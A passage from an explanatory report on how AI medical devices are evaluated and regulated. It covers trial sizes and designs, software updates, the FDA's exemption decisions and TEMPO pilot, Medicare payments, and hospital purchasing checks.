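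This is a good argument against a special rule for AI, but it does little to show that the present standard is adequate. Stewart and colleagues describe how doctors came to overuse CT, PET and MRI, which led to unnecessary procedures and to diagnoses that didn't help patients. They recommend more randomized trials of imaging. According to the University of Sheffield, health agencies in Australia, Ireland and Singapore already say they prefer evidence that a diagnostic product improves health as well as being accurate. A fair rule would apply equally to any test that does the same job, with or without AI.

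### What evidence each kind of device needs

These arguments suggest sorting devices by what changes for the patient when a doctor uses them:

| What the device does | Example | Evidence that would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans up images | Noise reduction in CT | Radiologists find the same abnormalities on processed and ordinary images |
| Takes a familiar measurement | Heart chamber volume | Agreement with the standard method, especially near treatment thresholds |
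| Finds the same cases with less work | AI as a second reader | A comparison on the same patients, then a study in ordinary care |
| Gets urgent cases treated sooner | Stroke alerts | A randomized trial of time to treatment, if speed is known to help, plus a check on patients who wait longer |
| Finds more or milder disease | Polyp detection, smartwatches | An outcome trial, or a trial with a well-validated surrogate |
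| Warns of danger or guides treatment | Sepsis alerts, the Hypotension Prediction Index | An outcome trial |

A product can belong in more than one row. If the pneumothorax program moves X-rays up the queue and radiologists would have found the same collapsed lungs anyway, a trial of treatment times is enough. If it leads radiologists to notice very small collapses they would have missed, researchers need to find out whether those patients benefit from treatment.

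How easily doctors can check a program's output also matters. A radiologist can see at once when a program has outlined a heart chamber in the wrong place. A doctor cannot check a sepsis score that quickly, so a mistake is more likely to affect the patient.

### The three-phase proposal

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a single sequence for AI devices, modeled on the stages of drug testing:

- **Phase 0, before clearance.** The company tests the software on stored data from diverse, representative patients and must report their demographics.
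- **Phase 1, around the time of clearance.** At least 500 patients take part in a prospective study in ordinary care, which measures safety and how well staff can use the software.
- **Phase 2, after clearance.** At least 2,000 patients at several centers take part in a trial with a patient-centered outcome. Researchers plan in advance to compare results by characteristics such as sex, age, race and language.

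The order is sensible because Phase 0 is cheap and can eliminate software that works only on the kind of patients it was trained on. Before anyone pays for a large trial, Phase 1 can reveal that nurses ignore an alert. Phase 2, the outcome trial, comes after clearance, so it would not keep a useful product off the market. The order does not settle who would make a company finish that trial once it could already sell the product.

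The reasons for the numbers are weaker. Abulibdeh and colleagues justify 500 by noting that most of the 34 linked trials were smaller, but the size of past trials does not show how large a new one should be. If 500 patients have chest X-rays and 5% of them, or 25, have a pneumothorax, a program that flags 22 of the 25 has a sensitivity of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 97%. That interval is too wide to distinguish a good program from a mediocre one. However, 500 patients would be plenty for learning whether staff open the alerts.

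They say 2,000 is enough to detect differences in patients' outcomes across subgroups, and compare it to the standard for new drugs. But they give no calculation, and the law on new drugs sets no such number.

### How many patients a trial needs

To choose a trial's size, researchers usually begin with the smallest effect they want to be able to detect. Let p₁ be the share of patients who have the outcome without the device, and p₂ the share who have it with the device. The standard formula for two groups of equal size gives the number of people in each group:

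n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive, a trial that seems to show an effect when the device has none, to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as the researchers assume.

Suppose an alert for very ill patients reduces deaths from 20% to 15%. A trial to detect this would need n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 900 patients per group, so 2,000 patients in total would be enough.

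In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers was 1.76 per 1,000 women screened without AI and 1.55 per 1,000 screened with it. A trial would need about 590,000 women per group to establish a difference of that size. The total, nearly 1.2 million, is more than 11 times the size of MASAI and over half the number of women screened in the UK each year. Even EDITH will have fewer than half the required number in each group.

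The same formula gives very different answers for effects that other trials reported:

| Outcome | Without the intervention | With it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-detected cancer in high-risk women offered an MRI (ScreenTrustMRI) | 26.1 per 1,000 | 4.8 per 1,000 | 520 |
| Death in very ill patients (invented example) | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| Death within 90 days (Taiwanese ECG alert) | 4.3% | 3.6% | 12,000 |
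| Interval cancer (MASAI) | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 | 590,000 |

The number of people a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how large a reduction the trial is meant to detect. If an already rare outcome were ten times rarer, a trial would need about ten times as many people to detect the same relative reduction. If the relative reduction were half as large, it would need roughly four times as many. Screening trials must be large for both reasons, because few healthy people develop the disease and better reading prevents only some of the harm.

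In a breast-screening trial of 2,000 women, only about three across both groups would be expected to develop interval cancers. Such a trial could not detect even a large benefit, and the device's maker might then cite the lack of a difference as reassurance. ScreenTrustMRI, however, needed fewer than 2,000 women.

The proposed subgroup comparisons need still more people. If one ethnic group made up a fifth of a 2,000-patient trial, it would have about 200 patients in each arm. With a death rate of 20%, the trial would reliably detect a benefit in that group only if the device halved the number of deaths.

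Even these calculations are somewhat optimistic, because they assume the reported effects are accurate. Trials that only just find a benefit tend to overestimate it, so researchers repeating the Taiwanese trial would be wise to assume a smaller effect and enroll more than 24,000 patients.

One threshold therefore cannot fit all devices. It would be better for a regulator to ask each company to state the smallest benefit that would justify using its product, and to run a trial large enough to detect that benefit. If the trial would be too large to run, researchers could measure a good surrogate outcome or study people at higher risk, as ScreenTrustMRI did.

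### Cheaper ways to run a trial

Much of the cost of a trial comes from recruiting people individually and following them up. Several designs avoid some of that cost.

Researchers can randomize clinics or hospitals and use the records that staff already keep. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) describes this as the typical design for trials of decision-support software. Randomizing by site also keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the software to patients in the control group. TRICORDER used this design in British general practices.

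Randomizing by clinic requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other and so each one adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial of very ill patients would need about 1,800 people (18 clinics) per group instead of 900.

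Hospitals may find a stepped rollout easier to accept because every site eventually gets the software. The Houston stroke trial and the Saudi sepsis trial both used this design. Researchers can separate the software's effect from other changes over time more easily with the Saudi trial's 45 wards than with Houston's four hospitals.

A registry trial adds randomization to a database that hospitals already maintain. Fröbert and colleagues (2013) used a Swedish heart registry to test whether sucking out a clot before reopening a blocked artery saves lives. They randomized 7,244 patients and found almost no difference in deaths within 30 days (2.8% with clot removal and 3.0% without it). The additional cost was only about $300,000, because the registry already collected most of the data. A European Union project on high-risk devices favors running large trials through registries or electronic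 databases (*Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*). Registry trials work best for outcomes that registries record reliably, such as deaths and cancers, and less well for pain or daily functioning.

Researchers can also concentrate on the patients whose treatment the device could change. If an old test and a new one give the same result, the patient's treatment will be the same whichever test is used. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, discuss a design in which every patient has both tests, but researchers randomize and follow only those whose results disagree.

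Suppose the tests disagree for 5% of people, and that acting on the new result would reduce deaths among them from 20% to 15%. Researchers would have to test about 36,000 people but follow only the 1,800 whose results disagree. An ordinary trial would also follow the other 95%, which would dilute the effect. If 2% of them died whichever test they had, the overall death rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.65%, and researchers would need to follow about 136,000 people to detect the difference.

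ScreenTrustMRI was close to this design, since radiologists had judged every mammogram normal and the AI had rated the women as high-risk. The design is ethically difficult because some people with a worrying result from the new test will get no further care. This is acceptable only while doctors don't know whether that care would help. Researchers also rarely know in advance how often two tests will disagree. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a way to adjust the size of this kind of trial while it is running.

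Modeling costs even less. Researchers combine the device's effect on a surrogate with evidence from earlier trials on how that surrogate relates to patients' health. This is reasonable for stroke software, because Saver's estimate links the minutes saved to patients' independence. It is less reliable for polyp detection, because the link between the additional polyps detected and cancer is uncertain.

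*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* suggests two more substitutes for randomized trials, which would be slow and costly to run for every radiology product. In an in silico trial, researchers test the software on digital data, such as simulated patients. This can expose a weak product early, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation. In target-trial emulation, researchers analyze ordinary medical records in a way that imitates a randomized trial. This can avoid some common errors, but it cannot correct for differences missing from the records, such as how attentive the staff were in the TREWS study.

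Randomization does not guarantee a good trial. In *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017) reviewed the quality of randomized trials of diagnostic tests and noted that these trials are very challenging to run. One difficulty in trials of AI is that doctors usually know whether the software is on.

### Software that changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, software may change while researchers test it. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year when the trial's results on interval cancers appeared in 2026.

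Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 mammography examinations from Norway's screening program. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without AI. The researchers counted how many examinations in each category received the highest score, 10:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
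|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by the radiologists (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Version 2.1 is more accurate than the older version by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.928 compared with 0.908. But the improvement was in cancers radiologists had already found. Among the interval cancers, which they had missed, version 2.1 raised 23 to the top score and lowered 24 others from it, so there was no overall improvement.

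The cancers that newly received the top score also seem less dangerous. Among invasive cancers, those newly scored 10 had a median diameter of 9 millimeters, compared with 13 for those that both versions scored 10, and about half were of the lowest grade, compared with a third.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that radiologists using the newer version might find more cancers than those in MASAI did. That is plausible, because only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious in 23 of the 58 screen-detected cancers that rose to the top score. The newer version may therefore help most where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. The Norwegian results give no reason to expect fewer interval cancers than in MASAI. The study used stored images from one manufacturer's machines, and nobody acted on the scores, so it cannot show how many women radiologists would call back or how many cancers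 they would find.

One response is to keep the same version throughout a trial and then check how far the results apply to its successor. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a design for this called BRIDGE. It applies to software that selects high-risk patients for a further step, such as an MRI. If both versions flag a woman for an MRI, the earlier trial has already tested what an MRI does for women like her. The new trial therefore needs to recruit mainly women whom only the new version flags.

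A simulated trial of Mirai, a program that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms, was based on the assumptions that 2% of high-risk women would develop advanced cancer within three years and that MRI would reduce this by 30%. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 high-risk women, 4,079 of whom would have an MRI. An older program had flagged 46.6% of the same women, so data from a completed trial of that program could be used instead of enrolling 9,503 of them. This would avoid about 1,900 MRIs, saving about $2.85 million at $1,500 per scan.

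The saving depends on the two programs being designed for similar purposes. Only 2.5% of the patients in Mirai's high-risk group were also in the high-risk group of a program trained to estimate breast density. The method also requires that patients, treatments and doctors' behavior have not changed since the first trial. If more high-risk women now take a drug that prevents breast cancer, for example, the old results will overstate how many cancers to expect.

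Doctors' behavior may be the hardest of these to hold constant. Nercessian and colleagues assume that doctors follow the recommendations of both versions, whereas Chen and Oberst allow for doctors trusting a more accurate program more. A nurse might respond faster to the same sepsis alert if the new version raised fewer false alarms. The old trial would then underestimate the new version's benefit.

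Chen and Oberst also show that some updates are easier to assess than others. Suppose a trial tested a sepsis program that raised an alert when the risk score passed 60. If the company later raises the threshold to 70, researchers know from the trial how patients above 70 fared with alerts and how patients below 70 fared without them. If it lowers the threshold to 50, no trial patient with a score between 50 and 60 triggered an alert, so the trial cannot show how alerts would affect them. Chen and Oberst recommend testing at least two versions in the same trial, which covers more kinds of patients and lets researchers check how much doctors' trust affects the results.

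### What companies can change without asking again

To cover future updates, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its application. If the agency authorizes the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application each time. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to the market and explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

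Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The maker of the pneumothorax program might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. The maker would promise to test each update on a separate set of stored X-rays and release it only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above fixed limits. A change that made the program diagnose pneumothorax instead of sorting the queue would need a new application.

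This should let companies fix problems quickly, and it makes them commit to a test before they know the result. But a plan based only on accuracy cannot show whether an update is better for patients. Transpara 2.1 would have easily passed a plan that tested only cancers found by radiologists, and nobody would have learned that the score did no better on interval cancers. If a device has been through an outcome trial, the plan could also require the company to check each update against the outcomes recorded in that trial. Nercessian and colleagues suggest using BRIDGE alongside such plans to decide how many new patients an update requires.

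### Reporting what was tested

Readers can judge whether a trial applies to the product they are using only if the report describes the software properly. Two sets of guidelines from 2020 address this by adding items to the general guidelines for randomized trials. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items for the protocol, which researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 for the report of the results.

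Both require researchers to state which version of the software they used, how they selected the input data, how they handled poor-quality images or records, and how staff used the output to make decisions. In the report, researchers should also describe any analysis of the software's errors and say whether others can access the software. For a trial of the pneumothorax program, readers would learn whether the software rejected blurred X-rays and what the radiologist was supposed to do after it flagged an X-ray.

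Abulibdeh and colleagues want journals and funders to enforce these guidelines. They also want researchers to register every evaluation that involves patients, with a public protocol, before it begins. Registration would make it harder to hide a disappointing trial or to change its primary endpoint unnoticed. It would also have made their own count much more reliable. But the guidelines do not specify which outcome to measure, so a trial that reports only how many polyps doctors found can follow them completely.

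## Who could require better evidence, and what are they doing?

The FDA, Medicare, private insurers and hospitals could ask for evidence that an AI device makes patients healthier, but few products have to supply it. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt a large group of radiology programs from review. It has also begun letting a few companies offer unauthorized devices to Medicare patients while the companies collect data on the results.

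### What the FDA can demand

In a 510(k) review, the FDA may legally request only the information it needs to decide whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. If nobody tested the predicate's effect on patients' health, the agency would find it hard to justify requiring an outcome trial of the new device.

The FDA has more freedom when it authorizes a new kind of device through De Novo. It then sets "special controls", which every later device of that kind must meet. By law, these can include patient registries and studies after the device goes on sale. The FDA could therefore have required makers of polyp detectors to track cancers, but it required tests of detection. For devices that go through premarket approval, the FDA can make a further study a condition of approval.

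Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a study of some devices already on sale. For software, the most likely ground is that a failure could seriously harm patients. A sepsis monitor might qualify, but a program that measures the angle of a spine probably would not. The FDA can usually require no more than three years of such surveillance, which is long enough to count deaths from sepsis but too short to learn whether removing small polyps prevents cancer.

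Manufacturers must also tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. This reporting works better for a broken ventilator than for diagnostic software. If the pneumothorax program fails to flag an X-ray and a radiologist opens it two hours late, the staff may never suspect the software. According to Aguilar (2026) in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, the FDA has pointed out that performance failures such as false positives do not appear as adverse events.

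In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked which measures to track, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response when accuracy falls. The request set no new requirements. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency's priorities for 2026 included new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance, which were still to come.

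Such monitoring could detect software that becomes less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. It would not show whether the software was worth using, because a program can remain 90% sensitive for ten years without improving patients' health.

### The petition to skip review

Harrison.ai, which makes software for radiologists, petitioned the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for some of its competitors' products as well as its own. A company that already had clearance for one device could then have sold similar ones without review if it met certain conditions, such as having a plan to monitor them. According to the FDA's notice, the petition covered programs that detect or diagnose disease on scans and programs that sort the radiologist's queue, such as the imaginary pneumothorax program.

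The FDA says the law lets it exempt a moderate-risk device from the 510(k) requirement when it can be reasonably confident, without a 510(k), that the device is safe and works. It received the petition to exempt radiology AI devices in October 2025 and more than 45 comments by the end of February, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed the exemption.

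The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that prospective trials of such software were still scarce and that the exemption would let in entirely new products as well as small improvements. The American College of Radiology wanted the exemption, if the FDA went ahead with it, to cover fewer companies and devices, and wanted the FDA to be able to see directly what exempt companies were doing, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

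On April 1, 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the most telling evidence, which came from the agency's own files. The FDA looked at several years of clearances for one type of detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a similar product on the market, so earlier clearance did not guarantee that they would test the next product well.

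The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice mistakes. A radiologist looking at a suspicious spot on a mammogram often cannot tell whether the software is right until the woman has had a biopsy. The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans for updates instead.

Harrison.ai argued that few adverse events were tied to these kinds of devices. This is weak evidence if the reporting system does not record false positives, and the FDA added that its own review may partly explain the low numbers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US health department made a similar argument for a wider set of exemptions, based on adverse event counts before and after emergency waivers. MedTech Dive reports that even some developers opposed that plan, and the government later withdrew it.

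Pressure for exemptions continues. The trade group AdvaMed (2026) argues that the FDA's limits on exemptions reflect how the agency understood risk in 1998, and that general rules on manufacturing quality and postmarket reporting are enough for many moderate-risk devices. A September 16 entry in the FDA's update log also concerns an exemption for radiology software. The law requires the FDA to publish its decision on a petition, so the entry may only be the formal record of its April refusal. The entry alone is not good evidence that these programs will soon be exempt from review.

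### What recalls reveal

In a 2025 study, Lee and colleagues examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024. The American Hospital Association summarizes the study in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

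The early timing suggests that more testing before authorization might have caught some of these faults. But the 43% is partly a result of when the study ended, because a device that the FDA authorized in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by then.

Lee and colleagues also found that most recalled products had no clinical validation, and that publicly traded companies accounted for more than 90% of recall events. They suggest that investor pressure to launch products quickly may explain the second finding. Another possible explanation is that large public companies make many of the scanners on the FDA's list. A scanner has more parts that can fail than a small program, and a company with products in thousands of hospitals has more chances to learn of a fault.

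A recall does not necessarily take a product off the market. The company may only send out a software update or new instructions, and may do so before anyone is hurt. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of harm, and an even poorer one of benefit. The first mammography software could work exactly as intended and still fail to help radiologists find more cancers, and no recall system would have identified that problem because there was no fault to correct.

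### Devices that reach patients before authorization

In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a company can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorization, while Medicare patients use its device. In return, the FDA expects the company to collect data on how patients do, share the data with the agency and eventually apply for authorization.

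The pilot covers only high blood pressure, diabetes and related conditions, chronic muscle or joint pain, and depression or anxiety. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the FDA will not accept devices that could pose a serious risk. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four groups of conditions. Companies can offer their devices under the pilot's terms only within ACCESS, a new Medicare payment program.

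According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, which normally protect people in research. It decides case by case which requirements to waive.

By August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies:

| Company | What it offers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with AI-based advice | Prediabetes and diabetes |
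| Cadence | A tool for managing blood pressure | High blood pressure |
| Limbic | Talking therapy by phone from an AI voice agent | Depression and anxiety |
| SonderMind | A phone app to use alongside therapy or medication | Depression and anxiety |

Some of the devices in TEMPO use generative AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes Limbic's AI agent, which holds 20-minute sessions by phone. Clinicians review what was said, receive safety alerts as they arise and can take over. Limbic says it gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The FDA has never authorized a device that uses generative AI, so the pilot allows patients to use one before any such product has been through full review.

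The pilot includes patients' outcomes from the start, which most 510(k) applications do not. The natural measures for blood pressure and prediabetes are surrogates, but they are far better studied than the number of polyps a doctor finds. Symptoms of depression, by contrast, matter to patients directly.

The weakness of the FDA's notice is that it does not ask for a comparison group. Suppose 100 people start phone therapy when they feel at their worst, and 50 are much better three months later. If 35 would have improved as much anyway, the therapy helped 15, but the company's data would show 50 successes. Some companies may choose to run a randomized trial. Without one, the FDA could learn that a device is fairly safe and that people use it, but not how much it helps.

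### Should access come before evidence?

The FDA is considering a similar exchange for generative AI more widely. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterward, MedTech Dive reports. One reason is that chatbots are harder to test. A program that marks polyps has one kind of input and one kind of output, whereas a chatbot can receive almost any question and give many different answers. The FDA says that the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", in a passage quoted by RAPS.

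The paper therefore suggests assessing these products a little like doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision. It is a request for comments and is not binding. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the amount of evidence required could depend on a device's risk, and that the FDA has not settled which generative AI products count as devices.

Companies and some officials favor early access. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, argues that the current rules predate generative AI and that the software lets a limited number of clinicians support many more patients. When the FDA (2026) announced the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device center, said the pilot would produce the evidence needed to make sure these products help people. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, wants plans that allow updates without a new application and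 "sandboxes" in which federal and state authorities would oversee trials of new products (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It also accepts that manufacturers should be accountable for their devices.

The case for early access is strongest where the alternative is no treatment. Someone who would wait six months for a therapist may reasonably prefer a supervised AI program now, even if nobody has measured its benefit precisely. Data from ordinary care can also be more informative than tests on stored files, because data from ordinary care reflect how patients and staff behave.

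The main argument against it is that the later evidence may be poor or never arrive. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the FDA's interest in monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but says that in her experience "that's not always happening". In its reply to Harrison.ai, the FDA raised a related objection to vague monitoring plans, which would have left each manufacturer to decide how to handle its own device's risks.

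Cancer drugs provide a longer record. The FDA gives some of them accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure, such as tumor shrinkage, and expects a later trial to confirm the benefit. Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 such approvals that were more than five years old and found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of them. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

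A similar condition would improve the exchange for AI devices, including under Abulibdeh and colleagues' three-phase plan, because a company has less reason to finish a trial once it can sell the product freely. Companies in TEMPO still have some reason to finish, because they need authorization to sell outside the pilot. Much depends on whether the FDA is willing to end a company's participation if its data are late or disappointing.

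### What Medicare and insurers pay for

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based mainly on the diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that buys the pneumothorax program usually gets no extra payment for using it, so Medicare never has to decide whether the program works. Private insurers are often in the same position, because the software's cost is included in what they pay for a scan or hospital stay. Insurers therefore make no separate decision about much of the software on the FDA's list, so it is too simple to say that they cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of outcomes.

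The main exception for hospital stays is the new technology add-on payment. A product normally qualifies if it is new, ordinary payments do not adequately cover its cost, and it offers a "substantial clinical improvement". Medicare then adds 65% of either the product's cost or the amount by which the cost of the patient's care exceeds the ordinary payment, whichever is less. If software costs $1,600 per patient and a stay costs $4,000 more than the ordinary payment, the hospital receives an additional $1,040. The add-on lasts two or three years.

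Medicare does not require a large outcome trial to show a substantial improvement. Viz.ai's stroke software qualified for up to $1,040 per patient from October 2020, nearly three years before the Houston trial found that it saved 11 minutes. Medicare approved its add-on payment for Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor in 2026 without a randomized trial of whether the monitor reduces deaths. Rules that took effect for the 2021 fiscal year also let devices with the FDA's "breakthrough" status qualify without showing a substantial improvement. The FDA grants that status to promising products for serious conditions, often while companies are still developing them.

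Medicare's add-on payment can encourage hospitals to try a product, but it does not depend on how their patients do. It lasts about as long as a good trial would take. Medicare could use that time better by paying the add-on only to hospitals that join a study.

Medicare has required better evidence before. In the 1990s it stopped paying for surgery to remove damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema because the evidence was poor. It then agreed to pay for patients who joined a randomized trial, which enrolled 1,218 people. In one high-risk group, 16% of surgical patients died within 30 days, compared with none of those who had medical treatment. Another group lived longer with surgery. Medicare now calls such arrangements "coverage with evidence development", though it often accepts a registry instead of a randomized trial.

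Under ACCESS, the payment program linked to TEMPO, Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition, and the amount depends on reaching measurable health goals. Medicare can remove organizations that do badly, and it will publish participants' results, adjusted for how ill their patients were. A company therefore has a financial reason to drop a device that does not work. It may also have a reason to recruit people who are likely to improve anyway, and the adjustment can only partly correct for that. The program covers chronic conditions, so it does not affect the imaging software that makes up most of the FDA's list.

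Private insurers have some power over services with their own billing codes, such as software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Blue Cross Blue Shield's long-standing criteria for new technology include whether it improves health outcomes. Insurers can use criteria like these to refuse to pay a separate charge, but they can't stop a hospital from buying software out of its own budget.

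### What hospitals can find out for themselves

A hospital can refuse to buy a product that the FDA has cleared. It can also test the software on its own patients first, typically by running it for a few weeks without showing doctors the results. For a program that detects pneumothorax, this would show whether it works with the hospital's X-ray machines and how many false alarms to expect.

Local tests give imprecise estimates of accuracy. If the program flagged 40 of 50 collapsed lungs, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The hospital could tell that the program had some value, but not whether it was as good as the maker promised. A single hospital would also have almost no chance of detecting an effect on deaths.

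Many hospitals do not check the accuracy of predictive models on their own data. Nong and colleagues (2025) reported that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Owens says that academic hospitals such as New York University's examine AI tools closely, but smaller hospitals often lack the staff to do so.

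Good purchasing questions cost less than a local test. For the pneumothorax program, a hospital might ask:

- Which version did the company test, and is it the version for sale?
- Has any trial measured treatment times or patients' health, and on what kind of patients?
- How many alerts a day should a hospital of this size expect, and how many will be false?
- Who will respond to an alert at night?
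- Who will check accuracy after each update, and can the hospital cancel the contract if it falls?

Some hospital groups let staff use only tools on an approved list. The list can keep out unchecked products if each entry names a version and a use, since software that is safe for sorting a queue may not be safe for ruling out disease. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI that recommends local testing and continued monitoring. Even if the Joint Commission required hospitals to follow the guidance for accreditation, they would still mainly be checking accuracy and safety. A large hospital group could learn more about patient benefit by putting a tool on the approved list at a randomly chosen half of its sites for the first year.

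### One national test or a choice for every center

Germany has begun a national program of CT scans for lung cancer in which software must help detect and measure nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each center must choose its own product. The Netherlands, which is preparing to use AI in breast screening, plans instead to test products centrally under strict protocols before buying any, then check their quality in use. Kicky van Leeuwen of the Health AI Register in Utrecht made this comparison in comments reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*.

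Van Leeuwen argues that the German approach is risky and inefficient. Centers have little guidance on how much evidence is enough or how to test a product locally, so each has to work it out alone. Products take longer to reach patients under the Dutch approach.

The evidence available to German centers is limited. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reviewed 16 lung nodule products on sale in Europe and found 60 peer-reviewed studies of them. Forty-two assessed diagnostic accuracy, one looked at whether doctors treated patients differently, and none measured patients' health. The lack of health outcomes is less worrying than it would be for a new kind of screening, because large trials have shown that CT screening reduces deaths from lung cancer among heavy smokers. Those results should still apply if the software helps radiologists find the same cancers, but they may not if it leads to many more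 follow-up scans and biopsies for harmless nodules.

A central test gives more precise results than separate tests at each center. If 100 centers each tried a product on 50 cancers, each would get an imprecise answer, while one test on all 5,000 would give a precise one and compare every product on the same images. But a mistake in the central choice would affect the whole country. The German approach spreads that risk over several products, and it could also show which one works best if centers recorded cancers, biopsies and follow-up scans in the same way. But centers that choose different products will also differ in their patients and radiologists. The British EDITH trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning each screening center one of several approved products, and Germany could do the same with centers that have no strong preference.
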